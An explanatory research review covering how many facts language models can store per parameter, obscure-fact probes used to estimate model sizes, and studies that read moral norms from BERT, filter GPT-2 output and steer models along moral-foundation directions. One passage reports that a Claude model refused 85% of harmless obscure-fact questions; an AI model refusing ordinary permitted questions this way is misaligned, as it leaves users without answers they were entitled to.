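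Lu and colleagues then repeated the size experiment on Wikidata, which contains about 15 billion facts. They estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, not counting its embedding table, to memorise them all in 100 epochs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had at most half a billion parameters.

### How many founding years fit

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Suppose it stores only the founding years of institutions, and every year in a 500-year range is equally likely. Each founding year then takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, so the model can store at most 1.56 billion of them. If each one appears only 100 times in training, the limit is about half that.

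A real fact takes more parameters than a bare founding year, because the model also has to store which institution the year belongs to, and it needs parameters for grammar and everything else it does. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for 100 exposures, a bare founding year would take only 9 parameters. Lu and colleagues' estimate for Wikidata works out at about 67 parameters per fact for the same number of exposures, so the 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 105 million facts.

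Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together. They put these at about 20.5 billion words, so they are assuming less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they did not measure. The claim also depends on the model seeing every fact about 1,000 times in training. It is compatible with Lu and colleagues' figure of 1,000 billion parameters, because that figure is for Wikidata, a much larger collection. Even at 9 bits each, Wikidata's 15 billion facts would come to 135 billion bits.

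### Obscure facts as a measure of size

If each fact takes up a fixed amount of space in a model, the number of obscure facts the model can recall should roughly indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this in April with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many asked when a museum or university was founded or a bridge was built, and others asked for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. A July revision removed 89 flawed questions, most about people or places that share a name with others.

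Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

Scores can rise in equal steps with every tenfold increase in model size while capacity grows in proportion to size, because each step reaches rarer facts. A tenfold increase adds 30 points at the fourth level of difficulty, but only 7 at the first, where almost every model can answer the questions, and 2 at the seventh, where almost none can. Even the best models answered only 22 to 28% of the most obscure questions.

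A fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. For well-known places and institutions, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Text about a famous bridge includes its name but seldom the year it opened.

The fit is close partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels, and dropped any that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong. This favours questions on which size matters. Five of the six were also among the 93 models, although predicting each model from a line fitted to all the others gave almost the same R² (0.907).

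Mixture-of-experts models provide a check on Allen-Zhu and Li's laboratory result. Across 41 such models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, while the number of parameters active for each token accounted for only 41%.

Li mainly wanted to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret, but the test gives only rough estimates. The 90% error band is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so there is little data to fit the line at that end. The test also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

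The April version had estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code set negative scores at any level to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems greatly reduced the estimates for the largest models. They still considered the basic idea sound, and Li's revision adopted a simpler scoring rule in response.

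Li's test also provides evidence on whether developers have learned to store more facts in the same number of parameters. On many benchmarks, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. According to one estimate, the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. If that applied to facts, a model of fixed size should gain 1.29 percentage points a month on the test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that depend more on reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month.

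Li concludes that factual storage does not compress, which is a slightly stronger claim than the data support. The 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.33 points a month, which on Li's scale would be equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times larger every year. The result clearly rules out a doubling every 3.5 months, but not a slower improvement.

### The challenge to linear growth

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University found in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) that the number of facts a model can memorise perfectly grows exponentially with the network's width, meaning the length of its embeddings. They argue that earlier researchers found only linear growth with the number of parameters because they trained their models too briefly and did not tune the training settings enough.

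They made up random facts with three relations, such as (Paris, capital-of, France) but without any meaning. Every entity and relation had its own token. For each set of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn all of them without a single error. They tried many combinations of training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li. For N facts, the required width d was close to

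d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

As the number of facts grew about 1,100-fold, from 45 to 49,920, the model's width grew less than sixfold. A statistical test rejected both a straight line and a power law, but sets of up to 6,240 facts would not have been enough to distinguish a power law from a logarithm.

The exponential growth depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh and colleagues followed a common convention of leaving out the embedding table, which has one row of d numbers for every token. In most language models, the vocabulary is fixed, so this table does not grow with the number of facts, but in these experiments every new entity added a row.

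| Facts | Width | Share of parameters outside the table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.00 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.33 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

A parameter stored in 16 or 32 bits can't hold 151.6 bits of information, so most of the facts must be in the table. Basareh and colleagues report that, with all parameters counted, the six largest sets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure was levelling off. Allen-Zhu and Li found almost exactly the same figure.

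A constant capacity per number also explains why row width grows with the logarithm of the number of entities. The largest set had 16,640 entities, with three facts about each. Naming one of 16,640 entities takes 14 bits, so the three facts about an entity take 42 bits. At 2.2 bits per number, they just fit in a row of 19 numbers, which is the width the researchers measured. With more entities, the bits needed per row grow only logarithmically, but the table gains a row for each added entity.

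Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities sharing them. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, and about three-quarters of its parameters were now outside the table. Counting all parameters, capacity was about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so moving most of the parameters out of the table did not make capacity grow any faster.

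There is therefore little conflict with capacity growing linearly with the total number of parameters. A language model with a fixed vocabulary can't add a row for each new person or place it reads about, and nobody has shown exponential growth in such a model. Adding layers didn't produce exponential growth either. At a width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the capacity less than sevenfold, from 730 facts to 4,850.

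Basareh and colleagues' criticism of earlier training methods is better supported. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier researchers had done, their models needed much greater widths, and needed no less width when some facts followed from others. With the full search, models needed less width for symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling) and for facts that combine two others. Lu and colleagues' finding that a reversed fact takes as much capacity as a new one may therefore reflect how they trained their models more than what a network can do.

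## Moral judgements read from BERT and used to filter GPT-2's text

Researchers can look up the right answers when they test a model on birthplaces. Norms are harder to test, because people disagree about many of them and few can be tested by filling in a single missing word. To show that models retain social norms as well as facts, Schramowski and colleagues needed a way to give any action a numerical score. They developed their method from a simpler one from 2019.

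### Matching questions with answers

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into an embedding. They embedded a question such as "Should I murder people?" together with the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", and checked which answer lay closer to the question. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the difference:

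score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

They averaged it over ten wordings, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?".

To find verbs to test, the researchers took about 20,000 from a set of word embeddings trained on Google News. They ranked these by how close they were to lists of positive and negative words, and kept the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative. On the question test, "smile" scored 0.35, "murder" −0.52 and "harm" −0.73. The positive verbs averaged −0.01 and the negative ones −0.37, so the dividing line was near −0.2 instead of zero.

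The verbs' scores correlated at 0.73 with their ranking in the Google News embeddings, but this compares two sets of embeddings and involves no human answers. Many of the verbs also have little to do with right and wrong, such as "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee" among the positive ones and "miscount" and "suppurate" among the negative ones. "Rot" scored −0.55, slightly worse than "murder". The method may therefore have picked up how pleasant a verb sounds as much as whether people approve of the action.

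Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) extended the method to phrases in a longer paper with the same main title. "Kill time" got a positive score and "kill people" a negative one. They also retrained the encoder on books from different centuries, news, religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. The scores changed with the text, as one would expect if they come from the training data.

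### From verbs to a direction

The question-and-answer method can only rate something that fits into one of its questions, so it is of little use for checking a sentence that a model is in the middle of writing. Schramowski and colleagues therefore looked for a single direction in BERT's sentence embeddings that would rate any text. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 64 verbs (the paper's main text gives 54, but its supplement lists 64). About 24 are friendly, such as "hug" and "thank", and 24 are harmful, such as "torture" and "slander". The rest include "eat", "travel" and "lie".
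2. They put each verb into the ten questions from the earlier work, such as "Should I lie?" and "Is it okay to lie?".
3. They turned each question into an embedding with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences, and averaged the ten embeddings for each verb. This gave one point per verb.
4. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the 64 points. PCA finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, called the first component, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on.

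They call the first component the moral direction, m. The score of any text with embedding u is its position along that direction:

score(u) = u · m

They then divided all scores by the size of the most extreme one, that of "kill people", which thus gets −1. Positive scores mean that an action is more acceptable.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "hug" at (3, 1), "thank" at (3, −1), "harm" at (−3, 1) and "rob" at (−3, −1). The points vary mostly in their first number, so the first component is (1, 0), and it accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the total variance. A new phrase at (−1.5, 2) scores −1.5, because only its first number counts. If −3 is the most extreme score, the phrase's scaled score is −0.5.

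PCA receives no labels or human ratings. It works here because the ten questions are the same for every verb, so the differences between the 64 points must come from the verbs. If the verbs differ mainly in how acceptable they are, the first component should reflect that. PCA doesn't indicate which end of the direction is good, so a person has to look at the verbs and decide.

The first component accounted for 25.6% of the variance, which the paper calls the majority, though it is about a quarter. That is still a lot for one direction, because 64 points can vary along at most 63 independent directions, and an even spread would give each 1.6%. With the older Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component accounted for 12.1% and the second for 7.9%, so no single direction stood out as clearly.

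### Comparison with people's answers

Schramowski and colleagues asked two groups of people 117 yes-or-no questions of the form "Should I steal money?". Of these, 23 had only a verb ("kill"), 82 added some context ("kill time"), and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little without context. The first group was 29 students aged 18 to 35, who took part at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The researchers recruited the second group online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and dropped people who failed control questions or gave the same answer almost every time, which left 234 of 282. Most lived in Brazil, India, Britain, the United States or Canada, and only five lived in Africa.

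The researchers put people's answers on the same scale as BERT's scores, from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes), so a human score of 0.8 means that 90% said yes. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online group's, accounting for about 60% of the variation in each. The second and third components barely correlated with people's answers (0.03 and −0.01).

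| Action | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
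| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The rows on killing are the best evidence that the score depends on more than the verb. Adding "time" raised the score for killing from −0.9 to 0.4, although "time" is not an especially positive word. Adding "a thief" turned the positive score for "helping" negative.

Other rows are badly wrong. "Eating meat" scored almost as low as "eating humans", though 90% of the online group approved of it. "Helping old people" scored much lower than "helping", though people approved of both about equally. Every stated purpose for a gun lowered BERT's score, but the online group was more accepting of a gun for self-defence than of one with no purpose given. The two groups also disagreed with each other, so not every mismatch is simply the model's error. The students were evenly split on eating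 meat, so no single score could match both groups.

The researchers also tested BERT with the fill-in-the-blank method of the LAMA test, using sentences such as "Stealing money is a ___ behaviour". They excluded the word "common" from BERT's answers, which often came first. BERT's top word for stealing money was "criminal", and its top three for greeting guests included "polite". But its top words for "harming strangers" were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", and its first choice for "apologizing" was "criminal". The paper gives no overall accuracy for these sentences, so one can't compare the two methods exactly. Still, these errors fit what Gekhman and colleagues found for facts, where a model's internal numbers ranked answers better than its output did.

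A further test used longer sentences from the ETHICS dataset, which contains pairs of nearly identical statements, one acceptable and one not. In one pair, the narrator shoots at a paper target 100 feet away in the first statement and at a person in the second. Without using any of the dataset's training examples, BERT gave the acceptable statement the higher score in 84.16% of 966 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One changed word is often enough to tell the two statements apart, but Schramowski and colleagues do not report how well a simple program that counts positive and negative words would do.

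OpenAI did not release GPT-3's internal numbers, so the researchers could only ask it the questions. After two examples ("Should I kill?" and "Should I love?"), its answers matched the majority human answer on 86.5% of the questions, compared with 54.0% for a random baseline.

Schramowski and colleagues describe their results as human-like biases, some of them bad. For example, the model scored "marry my girlfriend" and "marry my boyfriend" slightly differently. The researchers say they did not set out to show that a model can understand morality, and that nobody should take advice from its scores, which reflect the norms of the training text.

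### How much of the result comes from the method

The researchers picked the verbs themselves, so they may have built the moral direction into the data. To test this, they drew three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common English verbs and repeated the analysis. The first component accounted for 14.7% of the variance on average, and its correlations with people's answers across the three sets were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01.

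The first two results are impressive because, even in lists with verbs such as "fry", "import" and "supplement", the largest difference between embeddings matched moral judgement moderately well. In the third set the largest difference was something else, although that set included "kill", "defend" and "confess". The choice of verbs changes only the direction along which PCA measures the test questions, not the questions' embeddings. So the embeddings contain the moral information whichever verbs are used, but it is reliably the largest difference only if one picks verbs that differ morally, which amounts to light supervision.

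Nearly all the verbs in the human studies were also among the 64, which might have made the test too easy. This seems to matter little, because when the researchers used a different set of good and bad verbs with no overlap, the new first component correlated at 0.92 with the original.

A more serious objection is that Sentence-BERT had further training after BERT's pretraining. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT on a million pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They did this because BERT's own embeddings represent whole sentences poorly. When they averaged BERT's embeddings of the words in each sentence, the similarity between the averages had a correlation of only 0.55 with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were, compared with 0.61 for much older word embeddings.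 The larger Sentence-BERT model reached 0.77.

The moral direction depends heavily on this extra training. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the analysis with and without it. For an English model with plain averaged embeddings, the correlation with the online group's answers was −0.13. It rose to 0.86 after they fine-tuned the model on one of Reimers and Gurevych's two collections of sentence pairs.

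The fine-tuning may have caused this jump by teaching the model the norms, or the norms may already have been in BERT, mixed with so much other variation that PCA on averaged embeddings couldn't find them. The second explanation is more plausible because the fine-tuning labels concern logic, not morality. Still, learning that "he hugged her" contradicts "he attacked her" could well push good and bad actions further apart. Hämmerl and colleagues also found three exceptions without such training. A Chinese BERT model reached a correlation of 0.70, and a multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. Later, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei obtained moral judgements from pretrained models without human labels.

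This still weakens the claim that a moral direction arises from predicting text alone. Predicting text may well supply most of the information, but in the English BERT that Hämmerl and colleagues tested, PCA found the direction only after the model had been trained on labelled sentences. The older method has the same problem, because the Universal Sentence Encoder was also trained partly on labelled data.

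It is also unclear whether the direction represents right and wrong or merely pleasant and unpleasant. The correlations with people's answers don't distinguish the two, because most actions that people reject also sound unpleasant. A proper test would need many actions that are pleasant but wrong, such as pleasant betrayals, or unpleasant but right, such as unpleasant duties. None of these experiments has a separate set of such actions. The low score for "helping old people" fits a measure of pleasantness, while the negative score for "helping a thief" fits either reading. Hämmerl and colleagues found that the scores often depend on single words. Their English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of the words "like you". Negation also caused errors, as it did in Kassner and Schütze's tests of facts.

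### The filter

Schramowski and colleagues' third step was to use the moral direction while GPT-2 was writing. GPT-2 normally draws each token from a shortlist. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The researchers used both and then added a check:

1. Take each token on the shortlist and add it to the whole text so far, including the prompt.
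2. Turn each extended text into an embedding with Sentence-BERT and compute its moral score.
3. Drop every token whose extended text scores below a threshold t.
4. If fewer than five tokens would be left, keep five anyway, choosing them by moral score.
5. Let GPT-2 draw the next token from those that remain.

The filter was tried at three thresholds. At −0.5, it should remove only strongly negative topics such as murder. At 0, it should remove everything negative, including lies, and at 0.5 it should favour clearly positive text.

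Suppose GPT-2's shortlist contains eight tokens, and the texts extended with them score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6. At a threshold of −0.5, the filter drops one token, and at 0 it drops two. At 0.5, no token passes, so the filter keeps the best five. A high threshold therefore often leaves only the five best-scoring tokens to pick from.

The same thing can happen at lower thresholds if the prompt is hateful. The score covers the prompt as well, so there may be no single token that would lift the text above the threshold. The filter then still favours the mildest continuations, but it can't rule out toxic ones.

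Because the filter checks unfinished sentences, it may also reject harmless phrases. "Killing" scored −0.9 and "killing time" 0.4, but GPT-2 has to write "killing" first, so the filter may remove it before GPT-2 can add "time". Checking only finished sentences would avoid this error, but the system would then have to throw away and rewrite whole sentences.

The filter also requires a lot of computation. For every token GPT-2 writes, BERT must process one version of the text for each token on the shortlist. The researchers used BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as the small GPT-2. They do not report running times.

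### Toxicity with and without the filter

Schramowski and colleagues tested the filter on the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and on 10,000 texts generated without a prompt. The table shows toxicity probability, the share of cases with at least one toxic continuation.

| System | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, published results | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
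| GPT-2, filter switched off | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Word filter | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DAPT (further pretraining on non-toxic text) | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Moral filter, t = −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Moral filter, t = 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Moral filter, t = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Expected maximum toxicity, the average score of each prompt's worst continuation, shows the same pattern. On toxic prompts it was 0.66 with the filter off, 0.48 at a threshold of −0.5, 0.39 at 0 and 0.38 at 0.5.

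The fair baseline for the filter is GPT-2 in the same set-up with the filter switched off. Against that baseline, the filter at threshold 0 reduced toxicity probability from 0.71 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.29 to 0.07 on non-toxic prompts. The published baseline for toxic prompts, 0.87, comes from a different set-up. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt, whereas Schramowski and colleagues generated 10, which gives fewer chances for a toxic one. Schramowski and colleagues also lengthened GPT-2's shortlist so that enough tokens would remain after filtering. Without a prompt, the filter reduced toxicity probability from 0.43 to 0.07, a larger reduction than it would be from the published baseline of 0.31.

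The difference in the number of continuations also affects the comparison with other methods. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that their filter outperforms DAPT and PPLM, but they calculated those methods' figures from Gehman and colleagues' published texts, evidently using all 25 continuations per prompt. If a method's toxicity probability is P with 25 continuations, its probability with 10 lies between 1 − (1 − P)^0.4 and P. It is at the lower end if all prompts are equally risky, and higher if the risk is concentrated in some of them.

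For toxic prompts, this gives ranges of 0.24 to 0.49 for PPLM and 0.29 to 0.58 for DAPT. The moral filter's 0.31 falls within both, so the results do not show that it beats either method on these prompts. On non-toxic prompts, the filter's 0.07 is a clear gain over DAPT, whose range is 0.09 to 0.22, but it is at the lower end of PPLM's range of 0.07 to 0.17.

The same caution applies to extremely toxic text. For 2.6% of the prompts, DAPT and PPLM each produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.9, compared with 1.2% for the moral filter. A rate of 2.6% with 25 continuations per prompt could fall as low as 1.1% with 10.

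Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference on toxic prompts, probably because few tokens pass either threshold after such a prompt. The filter would then mostly keep the best five in both cases. In one of the paper's example prompts, men start swearing at the narrator and call the narrator something. At threshold 0, GPT-2 continued it with a sexual insult that scored 0.92.

Schramowski and colleagues report no measure of fluency, such as readers' ratings or perplexity, which would show how well the filtered model still predicts ordinary text. The filter probably reduces fluency, because it makes GPT-2 choose tokens for their moral score that it might otherwise rarely write. The paper's few samples suggest this too. One prompt, about someone "being an", normally leads GPT-2 to a vulgar insult. With the filter set to 0, the continuations began with "employee or contractor"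 and "out-of-towner", and at 0.5 with "angel in my life" and "honest person". Another filtered continuation includes the words "I think I think I get the picture". Unfiltered GPT-2 also wrote clumsy sentences, so these samples can't show how much clumsier the filter makes the text.

The experiment also can't show that the filter works because of moral knowledge. Schramowski and colleagues did not run the same filter with an ordinary toxicity or sentiment classifier in place of the moral direction. If such a classifier did equally well, a general sense of which words are unpleasant would be enough to explain the result.

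### One model checking another

This experiment uses moral norms from BERT to filter text generated by GPT-2. The two models learned from different text, so the filter does not depend on what GPT-2 learned from abusive web pages. PPLM, by contrast, needs a new toxicity classifier for each model it controls. In TU Darmstadt's *Tactful machines*, Schramowski stresses that the method does not need access to the parameters of the model generating the text.

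The filter needs access to the shortlist of possible next tokens at every step, so the university's statement is too broad when it adds that the method works with any language model. GPT-3's interface returned only finished text, so the researchers could not use the filter on it, although they expected it to work with full access.

A separate checker also adds its own errors. With a threshold of 0, a filter that scores "eating meat" at −0.6 would tend to steer GPT-2 away from recipes for beef stew. It would also tend to steer it away from news reports of a murder trial, since text about a crime can score low even if it condemns the crime.

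The results don't show whether GPT-2 has learned the same norms. It may have learned them and still produced toxic text. To show that a model can reduce its own toxic output, researchers would have to take both the judgement and the text from the same model, as Schick and colleagues did with self-debiasing.

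## How later models represent moral norms

It was unclear how much of BERT's moral direction came from predicting text, because Hämmerl and colleagues could find it in an English model only after training on labelled sentence pairs. Newer studies look inside larger models that have learned from text prediction alone. They bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Researchers can decode a norm from a model's internal numbers.
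- The model uses that norm when it writes.
- The norm is right.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so showing that a model uses a moral norm requires further evidence. Showing that the norm is a good one requires separate evidence, because a model can also apply a cruel norm consistently.

### Moral Foundations Theory

The 2026 studies of models' internal representations take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgements rest on five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity as opposed to degradation). Some versions add liberty. People and cultures differ in how much weight they give each concern. Care, fairness and liberty are supposed to form one group, which protects individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form another, which holds communities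 together.

Critics dispute that these foundations are innate, and some have called the list contrived. A rival theory reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. Language model researchers mainly use Moral Foundations Theory for its ready-made categories and questionnaire, which are useful even if the theory is wrong about human psychology.

### Six directions in OLMo

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of the six foundations. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other 8. All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on only 16 test sentences each.

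Each probe gives a direction, and the angles between the six directions show how similarly the model represents the foundations. The average cosine similarity was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. It would be close to 1 if the model had only one general moral direction, and close to 0 if the foundations were represented as unrelated. For six probes of non-moral properties, such as tense, topic and sentiment, the average was only 0.013.

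If six directions all have a cosine of c with one another, each has the following cosine with their average:

√((1 + 5c) / 6)

For c = 0.26 this is 0.62, and its square is 0.38, so one averaged moral direction would capture about 38% of each foundation's direction. This is evidence against a single moral direction fully describing what the model has learned, though such a direction could still be a useful summary.

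The direction found in BERT ordered actions from bad to good, whereas these probes only separate sentences with moral content from neutral ones, so a rescue and a murder could both score high. The probe results therefore don't quite refute the BERT result.

The comparison with non-moral properties is also a fairly weak test. Tense and topic have little in common, so there is little reason to expect their directions to be similar, whereas the six foundations all belong to one subject. Six kinds of emotion would have been a better comparison. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part may reflect emotional charge instead of morality, but did not run the experiment that could distinguish the two.

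The exact angles between the foundations' directions are not reliable. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the directions in a larger OLMo model from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. Each foundation's new direction had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.21 with its direction from the original sentences. The original directions for different foundations, calculated in the same way, had an average cosine of about 0.41 with each other. So a foundation's original direction was typically closer to those of other foundations than to its own new direction. Noise probably explains part of this, because there were only five scenarios per foundation.

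The saved training stages that OLMo's developers publish are more informative, because they show when the structure appears. At the start, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 2,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.31 and accuracy was 87%. The cosine peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. At these stages the model had been trained only to predict text, so the structure can't come from later training on labelled sentences, as it might have in Sentence-BERT.

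Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the two groups that the theory predicts. There are ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, and the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth. However, the test could not have confirmed the groups at the usual threshold of 0.05, because the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted split had fitted best.

Another experiment used dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, such as care and authority when a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. At the best layer, the directions of the two conflicting foundations accounted for an average of 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson takes the large remainder to represent the conflict, but it could equally represent style, since the dilemmas, unlike the original sentences, read like stories.

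### Fourteen models and real posts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (first published in January 2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues tested more models on more natural text. They used seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a version of each further trained by its developer to follow instructions. For each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, they averaged each model's internal numbers over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about social conventions.

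This comparison partly addresses the concern about emotional charge. A program that scores words for sentiment rated the loyalty scenarios as more positive than the conventional ones and the authority scenarios as more negative. The five directions are therefore unlikely to be a single direction that represents unpleasantness.

They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven pretrained models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on its direction than the comparison posts, so the moral structure was there before any instruction training. But the margins were small: in the median pretrained model, a post about authority outscored a comparison post 61% of the time and a post about loyalty 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. Perfect probe scores on matched, machine-written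 sentences are therefore weak evidence of how clearly a model represents moral content in ordinary writing.

Instruction training strengthened the separation for the care foundation in the smaller Llama model but weakened it for all five moral foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

The theory's two groups did not appear here either. Loyalty and authority lay close together in all 14 models, as predicted, but sanctity stood apart in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, sanctity had most often paired with care. These differences may come from the models or from the sentences and comparison texts, so neither arrangement reliably shows how language models in general organise morality.

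### Altering the moral representation

Yu and colleagues also steered their models' activations along each foundation's direction while the models answered a Moral Foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose or fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. For each combination, they chose the layer with the strongest orderly response, so the result looks somewhat more regular than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

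The researchers also pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire built on a different theory of values. The models' answers moved in the expected direction in 76% of cases, but their descriptions of their own politics did so in only 4 of 14.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested free writing in *The Straight and Narrow*, also from January. The two sentences in each of their pairs shared an opening, but one ended in a virtue and the other in a vice. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the narrator either volunteers or ignores the animals. The researchers subtracted the average for the vices from the average for the virtues, so their directions run from bad to good, as BERT's did. They added a multiple of this difference to Llama 3.1's internal numbers while the model continued neutral openings. GPT-5 then judged each continuation virtuous, vicious or neutral.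 The table gives the percentage judged virtuous.

| Foundation | Pushed towards vice (−2) | Unchanged | Pushed towards virtue (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 |

The effect is large in every case except pushing loyalty towards virtue, where a smaller push (+1) worked better, with 69%. But some examples suggest that the directions partly control mood. When the researchers pushed fairness towards vice, a narrator describing a group project became angry that a partner had not done his share of the work, which is a fair complaint about unfairness. The same push on sanctity made a visitor to a historic temple disgusted by its stench.

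These experiments show that steering a model along these directions can change its output. To test whether the model also relies on them in normal writing, researchers can remove a direction and check whether the output gets worse. Reblitz-Richardson did this with the larger OLMo model and found that removing a foundation's direction disrupted text about that foundation in particular. The result is only preliminary because there was no comparison in which a random direction was removed.

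### Judgements without human labels

Another approach is to have a pretrained model label moral statements itself. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which works as follows:

1. Give a few statements, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", random labels of true or false.
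2. Propose a label for another statement, or a new label for an old one.
3. Score the whole set. The score is higher if the model finds each label likely given all the others, and lower if labels contradict each other, for instance if A is better than B and B is better than A.
4. Keep the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck.

No human judgement enters the search. The researchers compare the finished labels with people's answers only at the end.

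The tests covered four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, each model's labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time. The instruction-trained versions of the same models did worse when asked directly. Fine-tuning three of the four models on their own labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning them on human labels.

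Results on the ETHICS dataset varied by task. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on common-sense morality rose from 65% with direct questions to 86% with the algorithm. On duties and justice, it rose from about 58% to 80%. On the utilitarian task, where guessing gives 50%, it rose only from 52% to 60%.

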